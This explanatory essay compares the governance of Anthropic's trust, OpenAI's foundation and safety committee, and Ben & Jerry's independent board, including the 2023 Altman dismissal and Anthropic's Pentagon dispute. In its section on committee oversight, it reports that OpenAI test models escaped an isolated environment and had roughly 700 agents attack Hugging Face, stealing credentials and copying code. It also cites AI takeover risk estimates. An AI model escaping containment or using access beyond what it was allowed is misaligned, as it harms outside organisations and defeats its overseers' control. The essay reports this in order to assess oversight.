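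In its filing, Anthropic describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Judging by the careers of the four current trustees, AI safety is the least represented of these. The first group of trustees included Paul Christiano, one of the best-known AI safety researchers and the founder of the Alignment Research Center. He has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not one for AI safety.

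The company can reasonably answer that choosing directors takes different skills from testing models. Someone who has run a central bank or a large scientific project has probably learned to tell when experts are hiding their doubts. The trustees can also ask the company for resources, which they could use to hire their own advisers.

That answer would be stronger if the directors had the AI expertise that the trustees lack. When Anthropic filed to go public, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan has useful experience from decades in an industry that must prove its products safe before selling them. But neither man is an AI researcher, so if the company's testers disagreed about a dangerous result, both the committee and the trust would need someone else to explain it.

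### Can the trust resist the people it oversees?

The harshest early criticism was that shareholders could undo anything the trust did. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the company hadn't shown that the trust "would be able to actually do anything that stockholders don't like". "Powerless" was probably too strong even then, because getting 85% of shareholders to agree on anything controversial is difficult, and the trustees could replace directors in the meantime. But the criticism of the secrecy was fair. For years nobody outside the company could check whether an override needed 85% of the votes or, say, 60%, which would be much easier to reach.

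The company's lawyers defend the design partly on commercial grounds, writing that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. This is close to the frontier test of viability, and it gives trustees a respectable reason to approve almost any release that keeps the company ahead. The trust has no stated floor, such as a minimum cash reserve, to mark when commercial arguments should start to count. Trustees have to judge that for themselves, knowing that others may be able to overrule them if they go too far.

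The founders are now more likely than the shareholders to cause trouble for the trust. They run the company, fill three board seats and can block most shareholder proposals. They also helped choose the first trustees, and trustees have chosen all later ones. Frazier called relying on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and said that the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

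Anthropic describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true, and their votes protect the company from a buyer who cares only about profit. If the founders wanted to delay a model and investors objected, the Class F share would help the founders delay it anyway.

But the founders have a financial interest in Anthropic, which the trustees are meant not to have. At the offering price of $83, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. If a release hold then cut the share price by a tenth, each founder would lose about $400 million.

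## How does OpenAI's nonprofit parent control the business?

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of OpenAI's business. OpenAI's founders have no special share like the one at Anthropic. One of the foundation's committees can stop the release of a model, which Anthropic's trustees can't do themselves. But almost everyone on the foundation's board also sits on the board of the business.

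### The profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), the founders later decided they needed a for-profit company to attract talent and raise large sums. Elon Musk, who donated $38 million, wanted control of it. The other founders refused, and he left the board in 2018.

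The next year the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. Under a hundredfold cap, someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything above that.

The cap removes an investor's financial reason to press for a risky release only once the investor has reached it. Until then, the investor gains from extra profit just as an ordinary shareholder does. A hundredfold cap could therefore do little about commercial pressure until the company had made its investors very rich. The cap mattered more for who would hold money and power if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and AI policy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes the cap as a limit on investors' influence in that case.

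OpenAI dropped the cap largely to raise more money. SoftBank had agreed to invest $40 billion, but half of that depended on OpenAI restructuring and lifting the cap. Altman also told staff in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with several strong competitors. A year later, he testified that moving to a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

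OpenAI had raised billions of dollars under the cap, so the cap didn't deter every investor. Still, SoftBank's condition is good evidence that keeping the cap had become expensive. The condition is also a real example of the tactic Weiss warns about, in which investors use conditional funding to change how a company is run. In this case, though, SoftBank wanted better terms for investors rather than an early product release.

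### How the nonprofit stayed in charge

OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, opened a review in October 2024. Under Delaware law she represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) recounts that she and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to turn the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would still control.

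OpenAI announced its new structure on October 28, 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called it "a substantial improvement" on the original plan but said it was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

OpenAI also renegotiated its terms with Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The deal gave OpenAI more freedom to use other suppliers but added to its financial commitments.

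### What the foundation owns and what it controls

At the conversion, the foundation received 26% of the business, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation's percentage has probably fallen since. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, Not For Private Gain calculates, the foundation's stake shrank to about 22.3%:

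26% × (1 − 122 ÷ 852) ≈ 22.3%

The smaller stake was worth about $190 billion, because the company's value had risen so much.

The foundation's control comes from a separate share class, Class N, so this dilution doesn't weaken it. (Anthropic also has Class N shares, but those carry almost no votes.) As long as the foundation holds its Class N shares, no one else can appoint directors of the business. The business also needs the foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the company or, with limited exceptions, issue other shares that can vote on directors.

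The foundation's stake in the company may affect how it uses that control. At November's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, the stake would be worth around $275 billion. If holding back a release cut the share price by a tenth, the stake would lose about $27 billion in value, or 27 times the minimum the foundation had planned to spend in the year from March 2026. The foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. OpenAI says this ties the foundation's resources to the company's success. The warrant also gives the foundation a financial reason to favor growth, which Anthropic's trust doesn't have.

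Before the conversion, the nonprofit stood to gain most if OpenAI became so profitable that investors reached the cap on their returns. Now it has a valuable stake even if OpenAI's success is more modest, and it can start spending sooner. But if OpenAI becomes extremely successful, investors will keep far more than the cap would have allowed.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not object to the conversion, but both obtained promises first. The main ones are in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) and in the commitments that Delaware Attorney General Jennings announced.

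| Subject | What OpenAI promised | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directors of the business | Only the foundation can appoint them, and it can remove them | Whether anyone else can remove them too |
| Safety and money | Directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues | What counts as a safety or security issue |
| Releases | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release | The exact terms of its contract with the business, which OpenAI hasn't published |
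| Separate directors | Within a year, a second foundation director would stay off the business's board | Whether that person had to come from the existing board |
| Resources | The business must give the foundation the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge | How much the foundation has asked for |

On safety issues, OpenAI's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This rule is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, because the directors aren't supposed to balance safety against profit at all. It makes no exception for commercial viability.

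Directors can still use the mission to justify commercial decisions. A director who votes to release a doubtful model because shareholders want the revenue breaks the rule, but probably could cast the same vote on the grounds that a bankrupt OpenAI couldn't help make AGI safe. Outsiders would struggle to tell which reason was behind the vote. The same reasoning could justify keeping up with rivals, although the OpenAI Charter, which the business has to follow, commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first.

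Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't publicly defined "safety and security", so it is unclear which decisions the rule covers. Suppose executives bring a launch forward by two weeks to beat a competitor, which shortens the testing. Directors can weigh the profit if executives treat this as a marketing decision, but can consider only the mission if executives treat it as a safety decision.

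The two states worded the requirement for separate directors differently. Delaware wanted at least two foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, to stay off the business's board. California wanted at least one "current" foundation director, in addition to the chair, to serve only on the foundation's board. In September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the foundation appointed AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who doesn't serve on the business's board.

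His appointment meets Delaware's wording. It meets California's only if "current" can include someone who became a director after OpenAI signed. OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to serving only the foundation, which suggests it expected an existing director to leave the business's board. It added a new person instead, so the directors who served on both boards stayed on both.

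### Who can enforce the promises

The attorneys general of California and Delaware are in the best position to enforce the agreements. California can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end its agreement with California without the state's consent. Delaware's attorney general can act for the nonprofit's beneficiaries. Employees, customers and campaigners aren't parties to the California agreement.

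The business's charter also contains the rule on safety and money, so stockholders might be able to sue over it, though few would want to. The foundation, a large stockholder, has a better reason to sue, but most of the people it would be suing sit on its own board. The two organizations are so close that the lawyer who signed the California agreement for the nonprofit was deputy general counsel of one of its for-profit subsidiaries.

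California can learn about some problems before going to court. Senior staff of the business must be available to meet with the attorney general's office every quarter, and the office can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review major transactions. The foundation must also give 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control or a change to the mission. This notice gives the state time to object or sue, but no power to veto the change.

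These powers are effective only if elected officials are interested in using them, and those officials' successors may have other priorities. Even so, OpenAI's nonprofit is subject to more outside oversight than Anthropic's trust.

### What would happen to a disputed release

Suppose OpenAI faced the earlier hypothetical dispute at Anthropic, in which some testers think a new model could help an attacker shut down a power grid.

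OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group would assess the model's risk and recommend safeguards. Stokel-Walker explains that Altman, or someone standing in for him, would then decide whether the model was safe enough. If he approved it, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee could still demand more safeguards or halt the release, even if the model met all of OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its contract with the business is supposed to give it "an effective approval right" over safety matters. The committee could therefore act in a single meeting, without first finding new directors for the business.

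The committee would have to know about the dispute, though. Its chair can attend every meeting of the business's board and receives the same information as the board, but this won't help him if executives don't tell the board that the testers disagree.

The foundation's right to staff and services could help more. The foundation could ask for researchers to repeat the power-grid tests and report directly to the committee. If the business disagrees about what the foundation reasonably needs, the foundation's board decides. In September 2026, however, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business. The foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March. When lawyers asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the foundation had safety researchers, he testified that the business "ensures safety" and called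 the foundation a "grantmaking organization".

If executives released the model anyway, the foundation could remove the business's directors or try to enforce its contract in court. Stopping the release would be harder if most of the foundation's own board sided with the executives. The committee's powers come from a resolution the board passed in September 2024. The board could presumably change it, although it would have to warn California before any material change.

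In a long dispute, the committee could legally ignore lost profit, but OpenAI would still depend on investors who might not wait.

### Has the committee stopped anything?

Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more data before its final review. He said the company hadn't pushed back. His testimony is better evidence of an oversight body affecting releases than anything known about Anthropic's trust, because he was under oath and described specific uses of the committee's power.

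The claim that the committee delayed models would be more convincing with the models' names and the length of the delays. Executives may have agreed to the delays because they respected the committee or because they lost little by waiting. There is no public example of the committee permanently blocking a model, or of executives trying to resist the committee and then giving way.

OpenAI's most serious known safety failure since the conversion happened before a release. In July 2026, models it was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. About 700 AI agents, copies of the models working on their own, took part, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had on June 27 connected suspicious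 activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required".

The committee can review how OpenAI both develops and releases models, so these decisions appear to fall within its remit. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI later announced that the committee would oversee the investigation. In August the company paused some training and testing of its next model, Astra, because of the model's hacking abilities, but the committee's part in this is unclear.

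Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organizations' systems during tests, in incidents that Not For Private Gain considers less serious. An oversight body can't prevent this kind of harm at any of these companies if it hears about a model only when the model is nearly ready for release.

### Almost the same people on both boards

Before Christiano joined, the foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the board of the business. The people who could dismiss the business's directors were therefore mostly those directors themselves.

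OpenAI says shared directors help the mission and commercial success "advance together" and avoid "fragmented governance". This has some merit, because directors who attend both boards don't have to rely on secondhand accounts of the business, and on safety questions they must put the mission first in both roles. The overlap is more worrying when directors have to decide whether something counts as a safety question, or whether to punish the business for a decision they helped make.

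Many of the directors also have other reasons to want OpenAI to do well. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten with commercial ties to the company or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Altman has invested in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers. The two directors the OpenAI Foundation added in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers. These ties don't prove that anyone has put business first. But the California agreement lets the business's board decide which of its members count as independent, even though many of them have such ties.

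CalMatters asked OpenAI in 2025 for more details about what would protect the foundation's independence and got no response, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His claim was too sweeping even then, because the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman in 2023. Kolter's later testimony about two formal requests for delay is further evidence against it.

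Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she thinks that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also stressed how little these companies have to disclose, which makes their governance hard to judge.

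Any member of the safety committee other than Kolter and Christiano sits on the boards of both the nonprofit and the business, and so may have to overrule decisions that they also oversee for the business. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who leads the committee, and Christiano are the main safeguards against this problem. Both can attend meetings of the business's board but can't vote there.

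Christiano brings technical knowledge that few company directors have. From 2017 to 2021 he led alignment research at OpenAI, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation says that in that role he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, weren't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that by November he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% and wanted AI labs to stop some of their work on algorithms "right now". These statements are decent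 evidence that joining the board hasn't silenced him, but they don't show whether he can persuade the rest of the committee.

### Musk's lawsuit and the planned listing

Musk sued to reverse some of the changes at OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped with the breach. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that he sought up to $134 billion from the defendants and asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman.

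A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge had indicated beforehand that she would very likely follow it. Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*).

The trial tested Musk's claims about OpenAI's history more than the company's present structure. Schizer, one of Musk's expert witnesses, testified that OpenAI had departed from customary nonprofit practice in several important areas. Piedmont Exedra explained that this opinion rested on facts Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume, including that Altman had released a model without a safety review. Musk's defeat will probably discourage other donors from trying to enforce the mission in court, which makes the attorneys general more important. But Kolter's and Taylor's testimony at the trial revealed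 information that OpenAI might otherwise never have published.

OpenAI hasn't yet sold shares to the public. It disclosed in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a listing (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the listing would come in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Brockman said in November that he expected the company to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

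The filing is confidential, so the public can't yet check how a listed OpenAI would treat the foundation's Class N shares or the committee's contract. Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that both would remain in place. A listing wouldn't automatically end the California agreement, and the foundation would have to approve any change that disproportionately harmed its Class N rights.

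If those rights survive, people who buy OpenAI's shares will have no vote on who joins the board. To end the foundation's control, they would have to persuade its directors to give it up, and most of those directors also help run the business.

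## What happened when insulated overseers acted against the business?

OpenAI's investors had no vote on the nonprofit's directors in November 2023, yet most of those directors lost their seats within five days of dismissing Sam Altman. The independent directors of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's were, on paper, just as safe from its owner, but they lasted only about four and a half years after their first public dispute with it. Anthropic's managers fared better after refusing the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, but they were not overseers.

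### The deal that protected Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it for social causes as well as profit. By 1999 its share price had fallen by almost half from its peak, which attracted buyers. Cohen and a group of investors offered $38 a share to take the company private, according to *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025). The directors instead accepted $43.60 a share from Unilever, the consumer goods conglomerate, in April 2000. They had insisted that any buyer accept an independent board to protect the company's social mission.

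That board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two of them, one with the chief executive. The independent directors filled the other nine by choosing their own successors, and nobody could remove one of them unless a majority of them asked for it. Fried and Reiter set out how the agreement divided power:

| Matter | Who had the main say |
| --- | --- |
| The social mission, such as sustainable farming and charity | The independent board |
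| Uses of the brand, including licenses | The chief executive, but the board could block a use that would damage the brand |
| Finances and operations | Unilever |
| Choosing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting the board |
| Anything else | Unilever |

A decision to stop selling ice cream somewhere could fall under any of the first three rows. Van den Hoek points out that the agreement had no procedure for resolving such conflicts and no provision for changing the structure later.

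For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disagreements private, although the directors sometimes considered suing. By the board's account, it won at least one of these arguments. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the plant open, which it could easily afford to do.

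### The decision on Israel

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under license since the late 1980s. He sold it in Israel and in the territories Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. A new version of the license left out the territories, but Zinger kept selling there. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of where they live, so Ben & Jerry's could leave the territories only by also leaving Israel.

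On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a promise to "stay in Israel through a different arrangement". The directors hadn't agreed to the promise and told NBC so, but they couldn't remove it from the website because the people who ran the site worked for the chief executive.

More than 30 American states had laws against dealing with companies that boycott Israel. At least six ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of the company's shares. Zinger sued, and Nelson Peltz, an activist investor who was already buying Unilever shares, urged its chief executive to end the boycott. Peltz later joined Unilever's board.

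Unilever settled with Zinger in June 2022 by giving him what he needed to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories without having to renew his license. This included the Hebrew and Arabic branding but not the English trademarks. The directors sued Unilever the following month for giving away control of a brand they were supposed to protect. The two sides settled in December, before a final ruling on whether Unilever had broken the 2000 agreement.

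In the settlement, the directors won Unilever's promise of $5 million for human rights groups of Mittal's choosing, subject to the company's reasonable consent. Unilever later promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to benefit Palestinian almond farmers. In March 2024 an arbitrator found that Unilever had reasonably rejected Mittal's first choice of charities. That November the directors sued again, claiming that Unilever had blocked donations and public statements and failed to keep its promise to the farmers. Unilever denied the claims.

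### How the new owner emptied the board

Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned instead. By late January 2026, only the company's two appointees were left on the board.

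A few months before the separation, van den Hoek had called the directors' control over their own seats "surprisingly resilient" and more effective than Unilever's contractual promises. That was fair at the time, because Unilever had fought the board for nearly four years without dismissing anyone. But Magnum then removed all the independent directors with two changes to the bylaws. The former directors are challenging those changes, and Magnum may turn out to have broken the agreement, but the board has been unable to do its job in the meantime.

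In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed most of the former directors' case but kept their claims about payments and governance, as Inklebarger (2026) reported in *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*. Cohen had said in June that Magnum was in the "process of destroying" the brand by stopping it from criticizing President Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (2026). Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's was still a "bold voice for social justice". In September Magnum accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" behavior, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Magnum made this accusation as an opponent in a lawsuit, so it is weak evidence about how well the board did its job.

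### OpenAI's five days

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on a video call. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. They also removed Greg Brockman from the board, and he resigned as president. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had made their job harder, but they gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed up to $13 billion to OpenAI, got a few minutes' notice.

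Over the weekend Microsoft and other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, pressed the board to take Altman back. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". This was legally defensible, since the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to the mission, not to investors, but it was a terrible thing to tell people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

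On Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. In response, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues to run a new AI research team. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. The signatories included Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive on Friday, and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

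Many employees also had money at stake, because investors were backing out of a planned purchase of their shares. Early on Wednesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat, according to Fortune (2023).

The timing suggests that pressure from employees mattered most. Microsoft and the other investors had been pushing since Friday, but the directors still refused on Sunday. They gave in within two days of the employees' letter. Investors couldn't vote the directors out, and probably couldn't have beaten them so quickly without the staff. Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat much more believable.

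At Ben & Jerry's, the employees had no comparable part in the outcome. Unilever appointed the chief executive, who ran the staff, and controlled the money and the assets that Zinger needed. Unilever could therefore bypass the directors without removing them.

### Was OpenAI's dispute about safety?

Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly out of concern for safety. They cite press reports that Altman was launching products too fast and telling the board too little. They also cite reports that he had clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

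The law firm WilmerHale reached a different conclusion after reviewing more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. In the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the decision arose from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

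The new board commissioned that review and never published the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. The board also had an obvious interest in moving past the crisis. But the findings did not entirely favor Altman. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, and Bret Taylor, the new chair, said the old directors had acted in good faith.

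Trust and safety are also harder to separate than the summary implies. A board that depends on the chief executive for information can't judge whether a product is safe if it doubts that information. Fried and Reiter cite a report that the directors didn't know OpenAI had released ChatGPT until afterward. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them. The directors may not have had a particular danger in mind when they dismissed him, but they could reasonably have thought that they couldn't oversee safety while he was in charge.

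If WilmerHale is right, though, the crisis is weaker evidence of what happens when overseers sacrifice profit for safety, because ordinary boards also dismiss chief executives they don't trust.

### Did both boards defeat their own aims?

Fried and Reiter argue that both boards caused "double trouble" by hurting investors and also getting the opposite of what they wanted. The Ben & Jerry's directors tried to end sales in the territories but left Zinger able to sell there forever. OpenAI's directors tried to remove a chief executive they didn't trust, but he stayed and they left. Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the company's more safety-minded leaders, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened if people with money at risk had chosen the directors.

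Fried discloses in the paper that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes, but he doesn't say which one. His involvement is a reason to read the paper's more judgmental passages carefully, especially those on whether the Ben & Jerry's directors went beyond their mandate. It doesn't make the argument wrong, and most of the facts come from court filings and news reports that anyone can check.

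The harm to Unilever's investors is real but hard to measure. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of its roughly $150 billion market value within a short period. Gioino puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same week as the boycott announcement, and Fried and Reiter cite a market report whose headline blamed rising commodity prices. A longer period also includes more of Unilever's other bad news, such as its failed attempt to buy drug company GSK's consumer health business. The states' pension funds sold almost $1 billion of holdings, by Gioino's count, but they sold to other investors, so the money did not come from Unilever.

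Even at the largest of these estimates, the boycott would not have threatened Unilever's survival. A rule that lets overseers sacrifice profit but not the company's solvency would therefore have allowed it.

OpenAI's investors narrowly escaped disaster. By February 2024 the company's valuation was nearly three times that of the year before. Fried and Reiter allow for this by saying that the directors harmed investors "or at least endangered" them.

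Whether the two boards defeated their own aims depends on what would have happened if they had done nothing. Zinger was already selling in the territories and would probably have continued. The directors' real loss was the chance to refuse him a license later and any influence over what he did with the brand. They did win promises of at least $25 million for causes they supported, though they say Unilever didn't keep them all. If they mainly wanted to take a public stand, they succeeded, but they lost a great deal by doing so.

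For OpenAI the comparison is even less certain. Sutskever might have stayed if he had never voted against Altman. But safety-minded people had left OpenAI before, including the founders of Anthropic, and nobody can say how many would have stayed if the board had never challenged Altman. OpenAI also has a safety committee with more explicit powers than the old board had, partly because two attorneys general insisted on keeping it. It is therefore hard to call the company less safe overall, although the crisis may have had little to do with the committee.

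### Bad design or bad execution?

WilmerHale found that OpenAI's directors had acted hastily, without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully or letting Altman respond. They had also chosen an interim chief executive who turned against them by the following Monday. A board with documented examples to support its decision, a committed successor and a plan for the share sale might have kept enough staff to survive. It might still have lost, because warning Microsoft would have given the company more time to organize against the dismissal.

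Some of these mistakes may have come from the design. Directors who don't answer to investors have less reason to consult them, and so get less practice at predicting their reactions. This is the best argument for Fried and Reiter's reading. But the staff's threat to leave, which defeated the board, would have worked on directors chosen by investors too, since any company would be in trouble if nine-tenths of its staff prepared to join a richer competitor. Investor-chosen directors would probably have avoided the fight, but that is an advantage only if Altman deserved to stay.

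The Ben & Jerry's directors failed despite having years to prepare. They announced a policy they couldn't carry out, since Unilever controlled the staff and the assets. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott was outside the board's mandate. The 2000 agreement tied the board to the company's "historical social mission", which they read as covering subjects such as farming and charity, and the company's articles describe that mission as "nonpartisan". But the same passage commits the company to trying to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities", which a director could honestly read as covering the West Bank. An AI company that asks its overseers to protect "humanity" gives them even more room for interpretation.

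Too few cases also exist to show how often insulated overseers cause this kind of crisis. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where overseers with a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests could override them: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Counting Ben & Jerry's up to 2021 and the other two up to December 2026, the three companies have operated this way for about 32 years combined, with two crises. If crises occur randomly at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about one every four years to one every 130 years per company.

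That count also leaves out the opposite failure, in which overseers give way to commercial pressure. These failures attract far less attention because they don't cause a crisis. During the two quiet decades at Ben & Jerry's, oversight could have been working, gradually giving way, or some of each.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

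Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of what happened next on a court opinion. On February 24, Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on February 26, and on March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

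The Pentagon had relied on two laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing the department's views on AI. But on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law, 2-1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing work the department considered necessary, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

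If a customer can treat a supplier's willingness to refuse as a security risk, a company with a strong oversight body may lose business even when the body hasn't refused anything.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on Pentagon work.

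### Did leadership matter more than structure?

Goldblatt's *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* uses the dispute to compare Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI had the most elaborate mission controls in the industry but did not visibly resist the government's demands. Anthropic had weaker controls and a chief executive willing to risk the business. Goldblatt concludes that "leadership conviction, not corporate form" made the difference.

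This fits what is known about the Pentagon decision. Amodei and his colleagues refused the Pentagon's terms, and there is no public sign that the trust told them to. It also fits the OpenAI crisis, in which a popular chief executive defeated a board with full legal control.

A comparison of two companies can't isolate the effect of leadership. Anthropic sells itself as the careful AI company, so it might have lost customers and staff by giving in. It could also afford to refuse. Two weeks earlier it had raised $30 billion, 150 times the full value of the Pentagon contract, though the label put far more than that contract at risk because nobody knew how many other customers it would frighten away. OpenAI may have objected in private, and its safety committee might not have had authority over the terms of a military contract.

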